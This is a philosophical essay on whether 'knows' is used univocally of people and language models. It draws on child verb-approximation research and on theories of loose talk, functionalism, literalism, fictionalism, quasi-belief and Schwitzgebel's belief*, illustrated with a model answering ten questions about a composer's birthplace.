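The linguist Karine Duvignau introduced the term "semantic approximation" in research on how children learn verbs. It refers to a speaker's use of a related verb instead of the usual one. *Semantic Approximations and Flexibility in the Dynamic Construction and “Deconstruction” of Meaning* (Duvignau, Fossard and colleagues, 2007) gives examples from French children. A two-year-old whose mother was peeling a potato asked, "Undress the potato?" A three-year-old whose mother had her eyes closed told her to "turn on your eyes". Sometimes the verb is closer to the usual one, as when a child says that a woman is "cutting" an orange she is peeling.

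Duvignau and colleagues showed people 15 short films of a woman doing things like peeling a carrot or tearing up a newspaper, and asked what she had done. Children aged two to four used approximations about 25 per cent of the time, and adults aged 20 to 40 used them 1 per cent of the time. Patients with Alzheimer's disease also used them about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for healthy people of similar age. The patients had presumably once used the usual verbs and could no longer find them.

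Gaume, Duvignau and colleagues (2008), in *Toward a cognitive organization for electronic dictionaries, the case for semantic proxemy*, distinguish two reasons for saying "undress the orange". A speaker who has the verb "peel" but chooses "undress" is using a metaphor, while one who lacks "peel" and makes do with "undress" is overextending "undress". They do not count overextension as an error, because the two verbs are related in meaning. *Semantic approximation of action verbs in German language acquisition* found that children used fewer approximations as they got older, as we would expect if many approximations fill gaps in a child's vocabulary.

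*Early Analogical Extensions* (Raynal, Clément and colleagues, 2021) studied how children's brains respond to these verbs. Thirty-five French four-year-olds looked at pictures of actions while listening to sentences. For a picture of someone peeling an orange, the verb could be the usual one ("peeling"), an approximation ("undressing"), a verb that merely goes with oranges ("pressing"), or a nonsense verb. Each child heard 40 sentences of each type. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word doesn't fit what the listener expects.

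Nonsense verbs produced a larger N400 than the usual verbs. Approximations produced a smaller N400 than nonsense verbs, and did not differ significantly from the usual verbs. Verbs like "pressing" produced a larger N400 than the usual verbs, and did not differ significantly from nonsense verbs. Raynal and colleagues conclude that young children classify an action by a general category, such as taking off a covering, rather than by the object involved.

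The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. Raynal and colleagues do not report a direct comparison between "undressing" and "pressing", and the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may be due to chance. They also excluded another 30 children, mostly because the recordings were too noisy.

Raynal and colleagues acknowledge that four-year-olds may not distinguish clearly between "undress" and "peel". If a child uses "undress" to mean just "take the covering off", "She undresses the orange" is true in the child's sense, and only adults hear it as an approximation. The same could be true of "knows". Someone who uses it to mean "can give the right answer" may be saying something true about a model, even if others think she is speaking loosely.

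### Is there a usual verb for what a model does?

Gaume and colleagues' distinction depends on whether the speaker has a more usual verb. English has several verbs that might describe what a model does with a fact, but none means quite what people mean when they say a model knows it.

- "Stores" is too weak. A memory stick can store a birthplace without being able to answer a question about it.
- "Encodes" describes a relation between the model's internal activity and some information. As the case of the Volvo bus showed, a model can encode a fact and almost never state it.
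- "Retrieves" describes what happens on one occasion, while "knows" describes a lasting state. Engineers also use "retrieve" for looking things up in documents outside the model.

The closest substitute for "knows" is "can tell you", which people already say of encyclopedias. But that phrase covers only answering questions, not other uses of a fact. Some philosophers have coined terms such as "quasi-belief", which few other people use.

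The same sentence might therefore be a metaphor when an engineer says it and an overextension when her neighbour does. The engineer could have said that the model encodes the birthplace and that this information affects its answers, whereas her neighbour has no better word than "knows".

Both differ from the child, who will learn the verb French already has for peeling an orange. If English has no settled verb for what models do, there is no usual word for "knows" to replace, and its use for models may just become part of its meaning.

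The research on children explains why speakers choose a word, but not whether what they say is true. Three philosophical accounts of inexact language differ on this. "The model knows where he was born" might be false but close enough to the truth, true because the model comes near enough to what "knows" requires, or neither definitely true nor definitely false.

### False but close enough

Lasersohn's theory treats "Mary arrived at three o'clock" as false if she arrived a few seconds later, because "three o'clock" refers to an exact instant. The context also determines which other times, a few seconds or minutes away, are close enough to three o'clock that the difference doesn't matter. Lasersohn calls this set of times a pragmatic halo. Words such as "exactly" shrink the halo, so "Mary arrived at exactly three o'clock" leaves less room for error, although it is strictly true in the same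 circumstances as the sentence without "exactly".

A sentence can be loose in more than one place. *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack* gives the example of someone who says she is going to a conference in Berlin when it is in Potsdam, which borders Berlin. Suppose a composer was born in Potsdam and someone says, "The model knows that he was born near the centre of Berlin." The speaker is being loose about the place and perhaps also about knowing. In Lasersohn's theory, the halo of the whole sentence comes from combining each item in one part's halo with each item in the other's. If "knows" has three relations in its halo and the place has two locations, there are six combinations, and the sentence is close enough to the truth if one of them is true.

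The halo of "knows" might include being able to answer the plain question. In the ten-question example, the model can answer it with the right town. A listener who only wants the town's name may not care whether the model also has beliefs or good reasons.

Which differences matter depends on what the listener is doing. Lasersohn imagines attackers waiting for a town to fall asleep. They can ignore a few people pottering about at home, but not the same number standing guard. Likewise, the model's error on the reversed question matters only to people who need to start from the town.

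Negative sentences cause a problem for this theory. Almost no ruler is perfectly straight, so "This ruler is not straight" is literally true of almost every ruler. But someone who says it usually means that the ruler has a noticeable bend. That meaning is stronger than the literal one, whereas a halo can only make a sentence easier to satisfy. *Pragmatic halos meet optimality theory* calls this a well-known problem and proposes revising Lasersohn's theory and combining it with another to solve it.

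"The model doesn't know where he was born," said of a composer, raises the same difficulty. If no model strictly knows anything, the sentence is true of every model and every composer, even when the model always answers correctly. Yet people use it to say that a particular model can't answer a particular question. Anyone who treats "The model knows" as loose talk has to explain why denying it is informative.

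### Near enough to count

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, gives an account on which the sentence could be true. He imagines a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, and describes what each of them did. The listeners have never heard these names, but they can work out from the story what the names mean. X is whoever did what the detective says X did, and likewise for Y and Z. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other three people, then they are X, Y and Z.

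Suppose the detective makes a small mistake. He says Y went to the attic at 11:17, but Peacock went at 11:37. Strictly, the story is true of nobody, but Y is still Peacock. Lewis says the names refer to whoever comes nearest to fitting the story, provided they come near enough and no one else comes equally near. In *Putnam's Paradox*, he makes a similar point about "Jack the Ripper", which can refer to the man who comes closest to having done certain things.

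Lewis suggests that words for mental states get their meaning as if from a story of this kind. The story consists of platitudes about the causes and effects of mental states, such as that people in pain tend to cry out. Since a few platitudes may be wrong, he requires only that most be true. If there were five platitudes and "most" meant at least three, there would be 16 ways to satisfy the definition: ten with exactly three true platitudes, five with four, and one with all five.

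On this account, the word refers to a state that fits well enough, so the statement is literally true. The concept is functional, like the one Alston proposed, but it allows an imperfect fit.

Knowledge also requires truth, so a causal role can't define it completely. But we can list some platitudes about people who know where a composer was born and compare them with the ten-question example:

| Someone who knows where the composer was born | The model in the ten-question example |
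|---|---|
| names the town in answer to a plain question | Yes |
| still names it when the wording changes | No, for the one rewording it got wrong |
| can use the fact in inferences | No, for the reversed question; unknown for others, such as which country he was born in |
| acts on it, for example by buying a ticket to the right station | Unknown, because it only answered questions |
| keeps to it when someone objects without a reason | No |

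The model clearly does one of these five things, or two if it would also buy the right ticket. Neither is a majority, so by this count its state is not close enough to knowledge, even though 70 per cent of its answers are right.

But Lewis's platitudes describe tendencies, and a single error on each awkward question doesn't establish a tendency. If the model usually gets the town right when the question is reworded, it satisfies the second platitude after all. With the right ticket as well, it would satisfy three of the five.

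Some platitudes may also matter more than others. Lewis considers, without endorsing, the idea that some are so important that nothing could count as near enough without them. His example is the platitude that nobody believes she is in pain unless she is. A critic could say something similar about inference, arguing that information a model can't use to draw any conclusions isn't a belief at all. This would be much less plausible for answering aloud, since people who can't speak still know things.

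Two further features of Lewis's account make it harder for a model to qualify than the table suggests. One is that "knows" refers to a state only if no other state fits the role of knowing equally well. Suppose one internal state produces the model's answer to the plain question and an unrelated state guides what it does when it buys a ticket. If both fit the role equally well, "knows" refers to neither.

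Lewis also defines all mental states together. The platitudes about belief mention desire, because what people do depends on both. Someone who believes that the composer was born in a certain town will buy a ticket there only if she wants to go. For Lewis, we therefore can't establish that a model has something near enough to belief without considering whether it also has something near enough to desire. He does allow that different states may play these roles in different species, so the physical difference between a model's state and a person's doesn't rule out belief.

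### Neither definitely true nor definitely false

Hartry Field's account, in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), concerns words that people introduced before they could distinguish two things. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his main example, the word "mass" as Newton's followers used it. Relativity distinguishes proper mass, which does not depend on how fast an object is moving, from relativistic mass, which increases with speed:

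relativistic mass = proper mass / √(1 − v²/c²),

where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 1.25 times the proper mass. At the speed of a cannonball, the two are almost exactly equal, so the Newtonians had no reason to ask which one they meant.

Field argues that Newtonian physicists' word "mass" partially referred to both proper mass and relativistic mass. Their claim that an object's mass stays the same as it speeds up is true of proper mass but false of relativistic mass. The reverse holds for their claim that momentum is mass times velocity. A sentence is definitely true only if it is true on both readings, and definitely false only if it is false on both, so these two claims are neither.

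"Know" might be like "mass" before physicists distinguished two kinds of it. People who can give the right answer usually also believe it, have reasons for it and can use it. If "know" partially refers both to the ability to answer and to the whole combination, "Ann knows where he was born" is true on both readings, and "The teapot knows where he was born" is false on both. "The model knows where he was born" is true if "know" means only the ability to answer and false if it means the whole combination, so it would have no definite truth value until people decided to use the word in one of the two ways.

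The speaker's word has a single use, which doesn't determine whether the word applies to the new case. This differs from analogy, where she would choose between two related senses.

The comparison with mass has a weakness. Newtonians never met ordinary objects for which the two masses differed noticeably, but people have always met cases of right answers without knowledge. When a pupil guesses correctly, we say that she didn't know the answer. A parrot that has learned to say a town's name doesn't know who was born there. If these cases show that "know" already refers only to the whole package, then the sentence about the model is false. A defender of Field's approach can reply that neither case is much like a model that answers thousands of questions correctly and fails on some rewordings. The way people already use "know" may not determine whether it applies to such a model, even if it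 rules out the parrot.

### Why seven out of ten is not 0.7 knowledge

If "the model knows" is only approximately right, one might use the proportion of correct answers to measure how close it is to being right. A model that answered seven out of ten questions correctly would then have 70% of the knowledge that Ann has.

But that proportion depends on which questions we ask. If we asked the plain question 90 more times and the model always answered correctly, its score would rise to 97 out of 100. The model would not have changed, and it might still fail on the reversed question every time.

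Two models with the same score can also be very different. One might always name the right town when asked about the composer and fail only on three questions that start from the town, so its ability is dependable but has a gap. Another might have a 70 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, which is much better than guessing but too unreliable to trust on any question.

A proportion makes sense for a set of facts, but the ten-question example involves only one fact. A pupil who can name seven of ten capitals knows 70 per cent of them because she knows seven facts and doesn't know three. We don't need to suppose that she has 0.7 knowledge of anything.

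We can measure how close Mary was to arriving at three o'clock because times lie on a single scale. Lasersohn doubts there is a general measure of how close a sentence is to the truth, since sentences can be wrong in so many ways. The five platitudes about knowing don't share a scale either, so we can't say how many reworded questions a model must answer correctly to make up for giving in to one baseless objection.

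### Who decides what is close enough?

Any account that relies on closeness needs a standard for how close is close enough. Lewis says only that near-realisation is "hard to analyze, but easy to understand". *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack* objects that Lasersohn doesn't discuss how conversation makes loose talk acceptable. That is a little unfair, because he briefly suggests that we may say something slightly false when the strict truth would include details the listener doesn't need. But he admits leaving this part of his theory vague.

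The usual reply is that the purpose of a conversation determines how precise a statement must be. In Lasersohn's example, a sleep experiment fails if even one subject is awake, so "The subjects are asleep" allows no exceptions. A quiz host and a biographer likewise need different things from a model.

An approximation works when the speaker and the listener share a purpose and have a similar idea of how loose the statement is. We all know that "three o'clock" may be off by a few minutes but not by two hours. We have no such shared understanding of claims about what models know. If a company says that its model knows medicine, it may mean that the model does well on exam questions. A patient may take it to mean that the model will give the right advice however she describes her symptoms. She doesn't know how loose the claim is, so she can't allow for it.

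Drawing further conclusions from an approximation is also risky. If Mary arrived at about three, we can infer that she had time for tea at four, but not that she caught a train that left at exactly three. Similarly, "The model knows where he was born" may be close enough for a quiz player who wants an answer, but it doesn't follow that the model would reject a wrong town, or that it was lying when it withdrew the right one.

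We cannot calculate how far a model's failure on one rewording of a question should lower our trust in its answer to another. This weakens the defence that "the model knows" is like the approximations scientists reason from all the time. If we treat a slightly uneven ball as a perfect sphere and overestimate its radius by 1 per cent, we will overestimate its volume by about 3 per cent. We can keep using that approximation because we can calculate how the error grows.

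Lewis's approach offers a better reply, because we can check each part of the role separately. If a model still names the right town when we reword the question many times, we can rely on it when we ask in our own words. If it also buys the right tickets, we can let it plan a trip to the composer's house. Each conclusion rests on the part of the role we tested, so we can draw it without first deciding whether the model comes close enough to knowing.

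## Do people who say that a model knows something mean it literally?

A sentence that someone means literally may still be false, and its words may not have their usual sense. People who once said the Sun goes round the Earth meant it literally and were wrong. Someone who calls porridge healthy means it literally but uses the word analogically. So "knows" is univocal for people and language models only if speakers mean it literally in both cases and use it to refer to the same thing.

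### Figdor's literalism

Biologists write that plants choose, bacteria cooperate and fruit flies decide, and neuroscientists write that neurons predict. The philosopher Carrie Figdor defends a literalist reading of such claims in *Pieces of Mind* (2018). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, literalism holds that when scientists state such things as facts, the words are literal and refer to the same capacities as in people. Literal statements can still be false, and Figdor allows in *Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* that only humans may turn out to have these capacities, in which case the biologists meant what they wrote but were mistaken.

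She compares the case with vision. We learn what vision is from our own, but other animals really see, however different their eyes are. She thinks scientists are now extending "decide" and "prefer" to other organisms in the same way, partly because one mathematical model can fit both them and people.

The drift-diffusion model, for example, describes a choice between two options. Evidence builds up in small, noisy steps until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. The average rate at which it moves towards the right option is the drift, v. If each threshold lies a distance a from the starting point, and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

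chance of a right choice = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)).

With a = 1, halving the drift from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of a right choice from 88 to 73 per cent and lengthens the average decision by about a fifth. *Why I am not a Literalist* (Drayson 2020) describes an experiment in which DasGupta and colleagues trained fruit flies to choose the stronger of two odours. When the odours were more alike, the flies' drift and accuracy both fell, as the model predicts. Figdor concludes that flies and people share a capacity for making decisions.

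Figdor also argues by elimination. She rejects Bennett and Hacker's view that such statements about non-humans are nonsense. She objects that calling them metaphors begs the question. We could call "decides" a metaphor here only if we already assumed that flies don't decide. That leaves the view that scientists use the words in a technical sense. In one version, "decides" refers to a real mental process in people but a mere pattern of behaviour in flies, and she finds no principled reason to draw the line there. In another, flies have a lesser form of what people have, which she thinks just makes humans the standard for everything else.

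The review identifies an option that Figdor omits. The words might refer to capacities in other species that are fully cognitive and similar to ours, without being lesser versions of ours. A defender of analogy could say this, so her argument by elimination does not rule analogy out.

Figdor wrote about living things, but she calls the restriction to biology empirical and says that advances in AI may end it. Literalism about language models would imply that "knows" is univocal when researchers state as a fact that a model knows something. It would leave open whether they are right in the ten-question example, and it would not cover a user's casual remark.

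### Traffic is not a liquid

Equations for the flow of liquids also predict the flow of cars, because density and flow are related in the same way in both, but nobody infers that traffic is a liquid. Drayson uses this comparison to argue that a good fit between the drift-diffusion model and flies' behavior doesn't show that flies make decisions. Psychologists built the model on the assumption that people make decisions, so it was never evidence that people do, either. Other models of decision-making, which describe setting a goal, recalling the options and picking a rule for choosing, have not been successfully applied to flies.

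Zhu and Griffiths found that language models' repeated probability judgements vary in the same pattern as people's. This similarity needs an explanation, but it doesn't by itself show that the models hold opinions about what is probable.

Drayson then grants, for the sake of argument, that flies do decide. Figdor thinks that if they do, our concept of deciding must have changed, because it used to be restricted to humans. Drayson replies that we may just have discovered more deciders. Functionalists had long allowed that octopuses and Martians could share our mental states, so she sees little sign that the concept was restricted to humans. Her reply counts against Figdor's claim that concepts are changing, but it helps anyone who thinks "know" is univocal, because the word could keep its meaning if we discovered that models know things.

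Figdor concedes that biologists can mean "decide" literally even if no fly decides. But if so, the experiments on flies can't be what makes their usage literal, and we have to look at what speakers are trying to do with the word.

### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

Keeling and Street ask whether researchers who attribute credences, or degrees of confidence, to language models mean it literally. They think the researchers generally do and that models may really have credences, but they doubt that the researchers' measurements of them are reliable.

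The first argument for the literal reading is that statements that a model knows something look like descriptions of facts. Researchers also support these statements with measurements, which would be strange if they thought there was nothing to measure.

Researchers attribute to language models confidence about films and much else, not only about which token comes next. Keeling and Street argue that this makes it implausible to read "The model is 95 per cent confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" as shorthand for a statement about token probabilities.

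That answer is premature. "The thermometer shows that you have a fever" is about a fever, but we can translate it into a statement about a column of mercury. The sentence about Fincher could likewise be shorthand for "When asked who directed the film, the model gives his name a probability of 95 per cent."

There is a better reason not to translate "confidence" as "token probability". Researchers try to measure a model's confidence in three ways: they ask the model to state a percentage, count how often it gives each answer to a repeated question, or read off the probability of a token such as "True". If "confidence" just meant the token's probability, the other two methods would be measuring something else, and it wouldn't matter if their results differed from that probability.

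Some researchers worry that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person. They would not worry about this if they only wanted a useful number for how far to trust an answer.

Keeling and Street also think that researchers mean to attribute the same kind of state to models as to people. They cite a comparison of models to two students who choose the same exam answer but differ in how sure they are. On this reading, "confident" is univocal and refers to a state that plays the same part in explaining behaviour whether neurons or computer chips realise it.

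Their evidence is about how researchers use the word "confident", and they allow that some researchers may not mean it literally. Shanahan accepts that researchers often use words like "belief" and "knowledge" as shorthand for precisely defined mechanisms. Each description may be right about different papers. A paper can also be introduced as a study of a model's honesty and then use "confidence" in its results to mean only a token probability.

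If the literal reading is right and models have no credences, all these attributions are mistaken. Keeling and Street consider whether credences explain what models can do, such as navigating a simulated place with typed commands and then describing it. Credences might explain these abilities, but statistical patterns in language might too. A probe that predicts whether statements are true does not establish that the model has credences either, because the probe could also succeed if the model had desires that happened to be stronger when the statements were true.

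### How confident is the model about the composer?

Suppose we ask a model whether the composer was born in a particular town, which is the right one. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.50, "absolutely" 0.10, "no" 0.15, "probably" 0.20 and irrelevant words 0.05. Keeling and Street consider three ways to turn such figures into a degree of confidence, and reject them all:

- Counting only "yes" gives 0.50, but ignores "absolutely", which means the same here.
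- Adding up every word that means yes gives 0.60. The words that mean no add up to only 0.15, so the two figures don't add up to 1 as they should.
- Dividing by the total for yes and no gives 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. Hofweber and colleagues measure confidence in this way. But it throws out "probably", which is a perfectly good answer to the question.

We have no obvious way to combine a 20 per cent chance of "probably" with a 60 per cent chance of "yes". These figures would also change if we reworded the question as "Is it true that he was born there?", and we have no reason to think that one wording measures the model's real confidence better than the other.

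Counting how often a model repeats an answer is no safer a way to measure its confidence. Operators often restrict the model to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the right town and 0.1 to each of three others. If the operator sets the total at 0.5, only the right town remains, and the model names it every time. Its apparent confidence rises from 70 to 100 per cent, although its weights haven't changed. Keeling and Street suggest removing the limit and using the same temperature as in training. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match the model's confidence.

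So on their account, someone who looks at the ten-question example and says that the model is 70 per cent confident is speaking literally and using "confident" as we use it of people, though she may be wrong.

### The bare model and the larger system

We say that a phone thinks it is in the car park, or that a mail server won't talk to the network. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called treating things as rational agents the intentional stance. Shanahan considers such remarks harmless, because nobody takes them seriously enough to tell the mail server to try harder. With language models, it is harder to tell whether people take such remarks seriously, because they do tell a model to "think step by step", and it then reasons better.

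Shanahan still denies that a bare model knows facts, even if we say that it knows which words tend to follow which. He thinks it is a mistake to treat knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word as knowing where Burundi is. He finds it just as mistaken as treating knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" as knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.

The nursery rhyme shows that predicting words is different from knowing a fact. But anyone who concludes that a network retains no facts because it was trained to predict words commits the redescription fallacy.

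Shanahan's test for a larger system is whether it can change its beliefs in the light of evidence about the world. Adding a program that manages the conversation doesn't give a system this ability. Adding a camera may not either, because a system might report a dog in every picture that contains a kennel. He also considers a robot that says it can fetch a cup and then does so. A user might say it knew the cup was there, but a wise engineer might hesitate to say that it really understood the situation. By "really", Shanahan means only that we would still want to use the word "understood" once we learned more about how the system works.

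On his view, the claim that a bare model knows where the composer was born is a figure of speech, and false if taken literally. The three errors are not what makes it false, since ten right answers would not make it true. The errors matter more for a system that can consult reference works, because it could have looked up the birthplace when the user objected. If it changed its answer without checking, that would count against crediting it with a belief.

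### Speaking as if

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether beliefs and desires really explain what chatbots do or are "at best an elaborate metaphor". Fictionalists develop the second possibility. "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is false as a statement about London's past residents but correct within the stories. A fictionalist about language models would treat "The model knows where he was born" the same way. On this view, we pretend that the outputs come from someone with beliefs, and what we say can be correct or incorrect within that pretence.

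This explains why people reason freely about what a model knows or wants, and then say "Of course, it doesn't really know anything" when someone presses them. But the pretence doesn't clearly settle whether the model knows the town in the ten-question example. Its outputs fit our imagining either someone who knows the town and slips three times or someone who is mostly guessing, much as the Holmes stories are consistent with his having any of several blood groups.

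Fictionalism also fits badly with the researchers whom Keeling and Street describe. They run experiments to find out how confident a model is, and they don't seem to be pretending that it has any confidence. A fictionalist could reply that they should be pretending, but that is a proposal for how to talk rather than an account of what they mean.

Adam Toon's *Mind as Metaphor* (2023) defends fictionalism about human minds, the view that talk of what people believe is a useful fiction. If that view is right and extends to what people know, then "Ann knows" and "the model knows" could be part of the same pretence. "Knows" would then be univocal, though neither attribution would be literally true.

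### From answering a question to having a mind

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that people who say a model knows something can be speaking literally, rather than in pretence, metaphor or loose speech. They start from plain descriptions of what a model does, such as that ChatGPT answered a question. They argue that answering questions involves knowledge, knowledge involves belief, and action involves intention, so anyone who accepts the plain description has to accept a network of mental states. On this view "knows" is univocal, and models do know things.

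The argument assumes that "answered" is meant literally. We also say that a cash machine tells us our balance, but few people conclude that it has beliefs. Critics who think that a model's outputs assert nothing will say that "answered" is no more literal than "tells". Cappelen and Dever need to show that the range of things models do justifies taking "answered" literally.

Even if it does, the argument doesn't establish that a model knows any particular fact. A pupil who guesses a birthplace answers without knowing, and her guess shows only that she knows other things, such as what a birthplace is. Similarly, the model's seven right answers don't prove that it knows where the composer was born. Its three wrong answers don't undermine the claim that it has a mind, since people make mistakes too.

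### Generalised attitudes and quasi-beliefs

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) tries to describe models without settling whether they have minds. He points out that we already have less loaded words for AI systems. We say that a system has a model of the world, goals and probabilities, where we would say that a person has beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence. Believing a claim and wanting it to be true are both attitudes to that claim, which philosophers call propositional attitudes. Chalmers proposes a wider class of "generalized propositional attitudes", which need not be mental. Even a thermostat may have them, because it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70.

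He explains why researchers need attitudes and not just concepts. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Likewise, if we found the composer and the town active in a model, we wouldn't know whether it represents him as having been born or having died there.

Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from lasting ones. A neural network would encode active attitudes in its activations and lasting ones in its weights. In the ten-question example, the weights could encode a lasting attitude to the right town while the activations varied from one context to the next. But a lasting belief has to become active when it is needed, and it is unclear from the example whether this one does so often enough.

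"Generalized attitude" is a technical term, but it has the same sense for thermostats, models and people, and would pass Scotus's tests. Its drawback is that it covers so much. If even a thermostat can have a generalized attitude, learning that a model has one does little to help us judge whether we can rely on its answer.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers the narrower term "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes it. He attributes quasi-beliefs to a virtual entity that depends on the memory of one conversation, rather than to the model in the abstract. The ten answers could then come from ten entities, only some of which have the right quasi-belief, as they could if each conversation created a separate agent.

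Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, an early chat program that used simple rules to turn users' statements into questions, could also be said to quasi-desire to learn more about the user, yet it seems to differ from a language model in kind, not degree. Chalmers could reply that ELIZA's behaviour fits the desire only for a few exchanges, while a language model's can fit a belief across many tasks. Congdon also thinks that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. Using the prefix "quasi-" leaves that question open and lets people study a model's behaviour in the meantime.

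### Belief with an asterisk

For Schwitzgebel, the dispositions that make up a belief include dispositions to have conscious experiences, not just to behave and reason in certain ways. It may remain unclear for a long time whether AI systems have experiences. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, therefore defines "belief\*", which requires only the behaviour and the reasoning. A language model believes\* a claim if, roughly:

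- it consistently affirms the claim when someone asks about it directly;
- it frequently affirms the claim when it is relevant to something else the model is writing;
- it rarely denies the claim, denies what plainly follows from it, or professes ignorance;
- it commonly draws conclusions from the claim and its other beliefs\* when they matter to what it is writing;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence against the claim appears.

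If the errors in the ten-question example are typical, the model does not believe\* that the composer was born in the right town, because it names other towns too often and gives up the right one when someone objects without giving evidence. It may believe\* this if each error was a rare accident. Schwitzgebel does not want a sharp line here and recommends attributing a belief\* when doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand.

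In March 2025 he judged that models did not generally meet his conditions. GPT-4.5 sometimes ranked waffles above eggs and sometimes the reverse. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and, a few lines later, cobalt. But he found models very stable on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Since newer models contradict themselves less, they probably believe\* more.

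Schwitzgebel argues that we should attribute beliefs based on dispositions, regardless of what produces them. Suppose Trina and Jordan both think that plaid dungarees are hideous. They act, reason and feel alike, but Jordan's mind is built differently. If we said that Trina "believes" it and Jordan "schmelieves" it, we would soon want a third word for what they have in common, and would use it most of the time. He concludes that we meant this shared state by "believe" all along, or should have.

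The argument would make "believe" univocal for beings as different as humans and aliens. It does not extend so easily to language models, because Jordan has the same feelings as Trina and a model may have none. Schwitzgebel adds the asterisk for this reason. He thinks a system without experiences could at best be an in-between case of a believer in the present sense of the word, even if it was a perfect believer\*.

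He doesn't expect the distinction to last. If a nursing robot goes straight to the drawer where it left the pills, people will say it knows where they are, or, if someone has secretly moved them, that it thinks they are still there. People don't pronounce the asterisk when they speak, and in time the technical sense may become the ordinary one. "Believes" would then be univocal because its meaning had changed. The model in the ten-question example would still answer as inconsistently as before.

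### Concepts that travel

Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, argues that the concept of explanation travels from one practice to another, remaining recognisable but taking on slightly different features in each. In a quarrel, an explanation gives someone's reason for being angry. In a laboratory it may give the cause of a result, and in a mathematics lesson it helps pupils follow a proof. Stokhof argues that none of these is the real concept of explanation.

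Stokhof applies this idea to understanding, which he regards as an ability. We expect less of a schoolchild who understands calculus than of a professor, and something different of an engineer. So he rejects the demand for a yes-or-no answer to "Do AI systems understand?" and asks instead what someone expects of them in a particular practice.

Stokhof's approach is a little harder to apply to "knows" than to "understands," because knowing a fact doesn't come in degrees. Someone can understand calculus a little, but can't know a little that a composer was born in a certain town. To apply the approach to "knows," we would have to say that practices differ in what they require of someone who knows such a fact. A quiz team requires someone who knows the birthplace to name the town. A court also requires a witness who knows it to explain how she found out and stand by her answer under questioning.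 The model in the ten-question example might meet the quiz team's requirement, but not the court's.

He adds that something can share an ability with people without taking part in what they do. We can compare a sprinter's speed with a cheetah's, but we don't enter cheetahs in athletics competitions. Likewise, a model could name birthplaces better than any historian without anyone treating it as a witness.

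A travelling concept is close to an analogical one, since its uses differ but are systematically related. Stokhof would rather call it one concept with changing features. As with contextualism, the differences don't distinguish models from people, since a human witness also has to meet the court's standard.

### What ordinary users mean

Most of these arguments are about what philosophers and scientists mean. Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT, and about two thirds attributed at least some degree of conscious experience to it. Those who used it more tended to attribute more. Many people may therefore regard mental descriptions of ChatGPT as more than figures of speech. But the survey was about consciousness, and someone can think that a system knows many facts without thinking that it feels anything.

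To study "knows" directly, researchers could show two groups the same ten answers about the composer, telling one group that they came from a pupil and the other that they came from a language model. If equal numbers said "knows" in both groups, that would suggest that people apply the same standard. A lower figure for the model would be harder to interpret, because respondents might be using the word in another sense, or using it in the same sense but doubting that models have beliefs. It would help to ask those who said "knows" whether they would take it back if they learned that the pupil or the model had no beliefs about composers. If they took it back for the pupil but not for the model, they would probably be using two senses.

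### Choosing the words

People who want to avoid a misleading "knows" have several alternatives. Shanahan accepts "encodes", "stores" and "contains", as we might say them of an encyclopedia, and he commends researchers who write of "factual associations" in a model. Each choice has a cost:

| Wording | Applied to the ten-question example | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| "The model encodes the birthplace" | May be true throughout, even when the answer is wrong | Any promise that the model will state or use the fact |
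| "The model associates him with the town" | Fits the seven right answers | Truth, because a model can associate him with a wrong town just as firmly |
| "The model quasi-believes that he was born there" | Depends on the conversation | A verdict on whether it really believes anything |
| "The model believes\* that he was born there" | False if the errors are typical | Familiarity, and the asterisk in speech |
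| "The model names the right town when asked plainly, but not when asked in reverse" | Exactly what happened, if it keeps happening | Brevity, and any prediction about other wordings |

Listing the contexts in which a model answers correctly is the most informative choice for someone deciding whether to use it, but the list can only include contexts that somebody has tested. Saying that the model "knows" something leads us to expect right answers to questions nobody has asked yet. If we replace "knows" with a list, we also lose the suggestion that one thing explains the model's successes.

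Writers can keep some of that explanation by stating a general claim together with its known exceptions. For example, they could write that the model reliably gives composers' birthplaces in reply to direct questions, however they are worded, but often fails when the question starts from the town. This claim predicts answers about composers outside the test. It is also easier to refute than a list, because one new wording that regularly produced wrong towns would be enough. The ten-question example doesn't support this claim, because it includes only one rewording, which the model got wrong.
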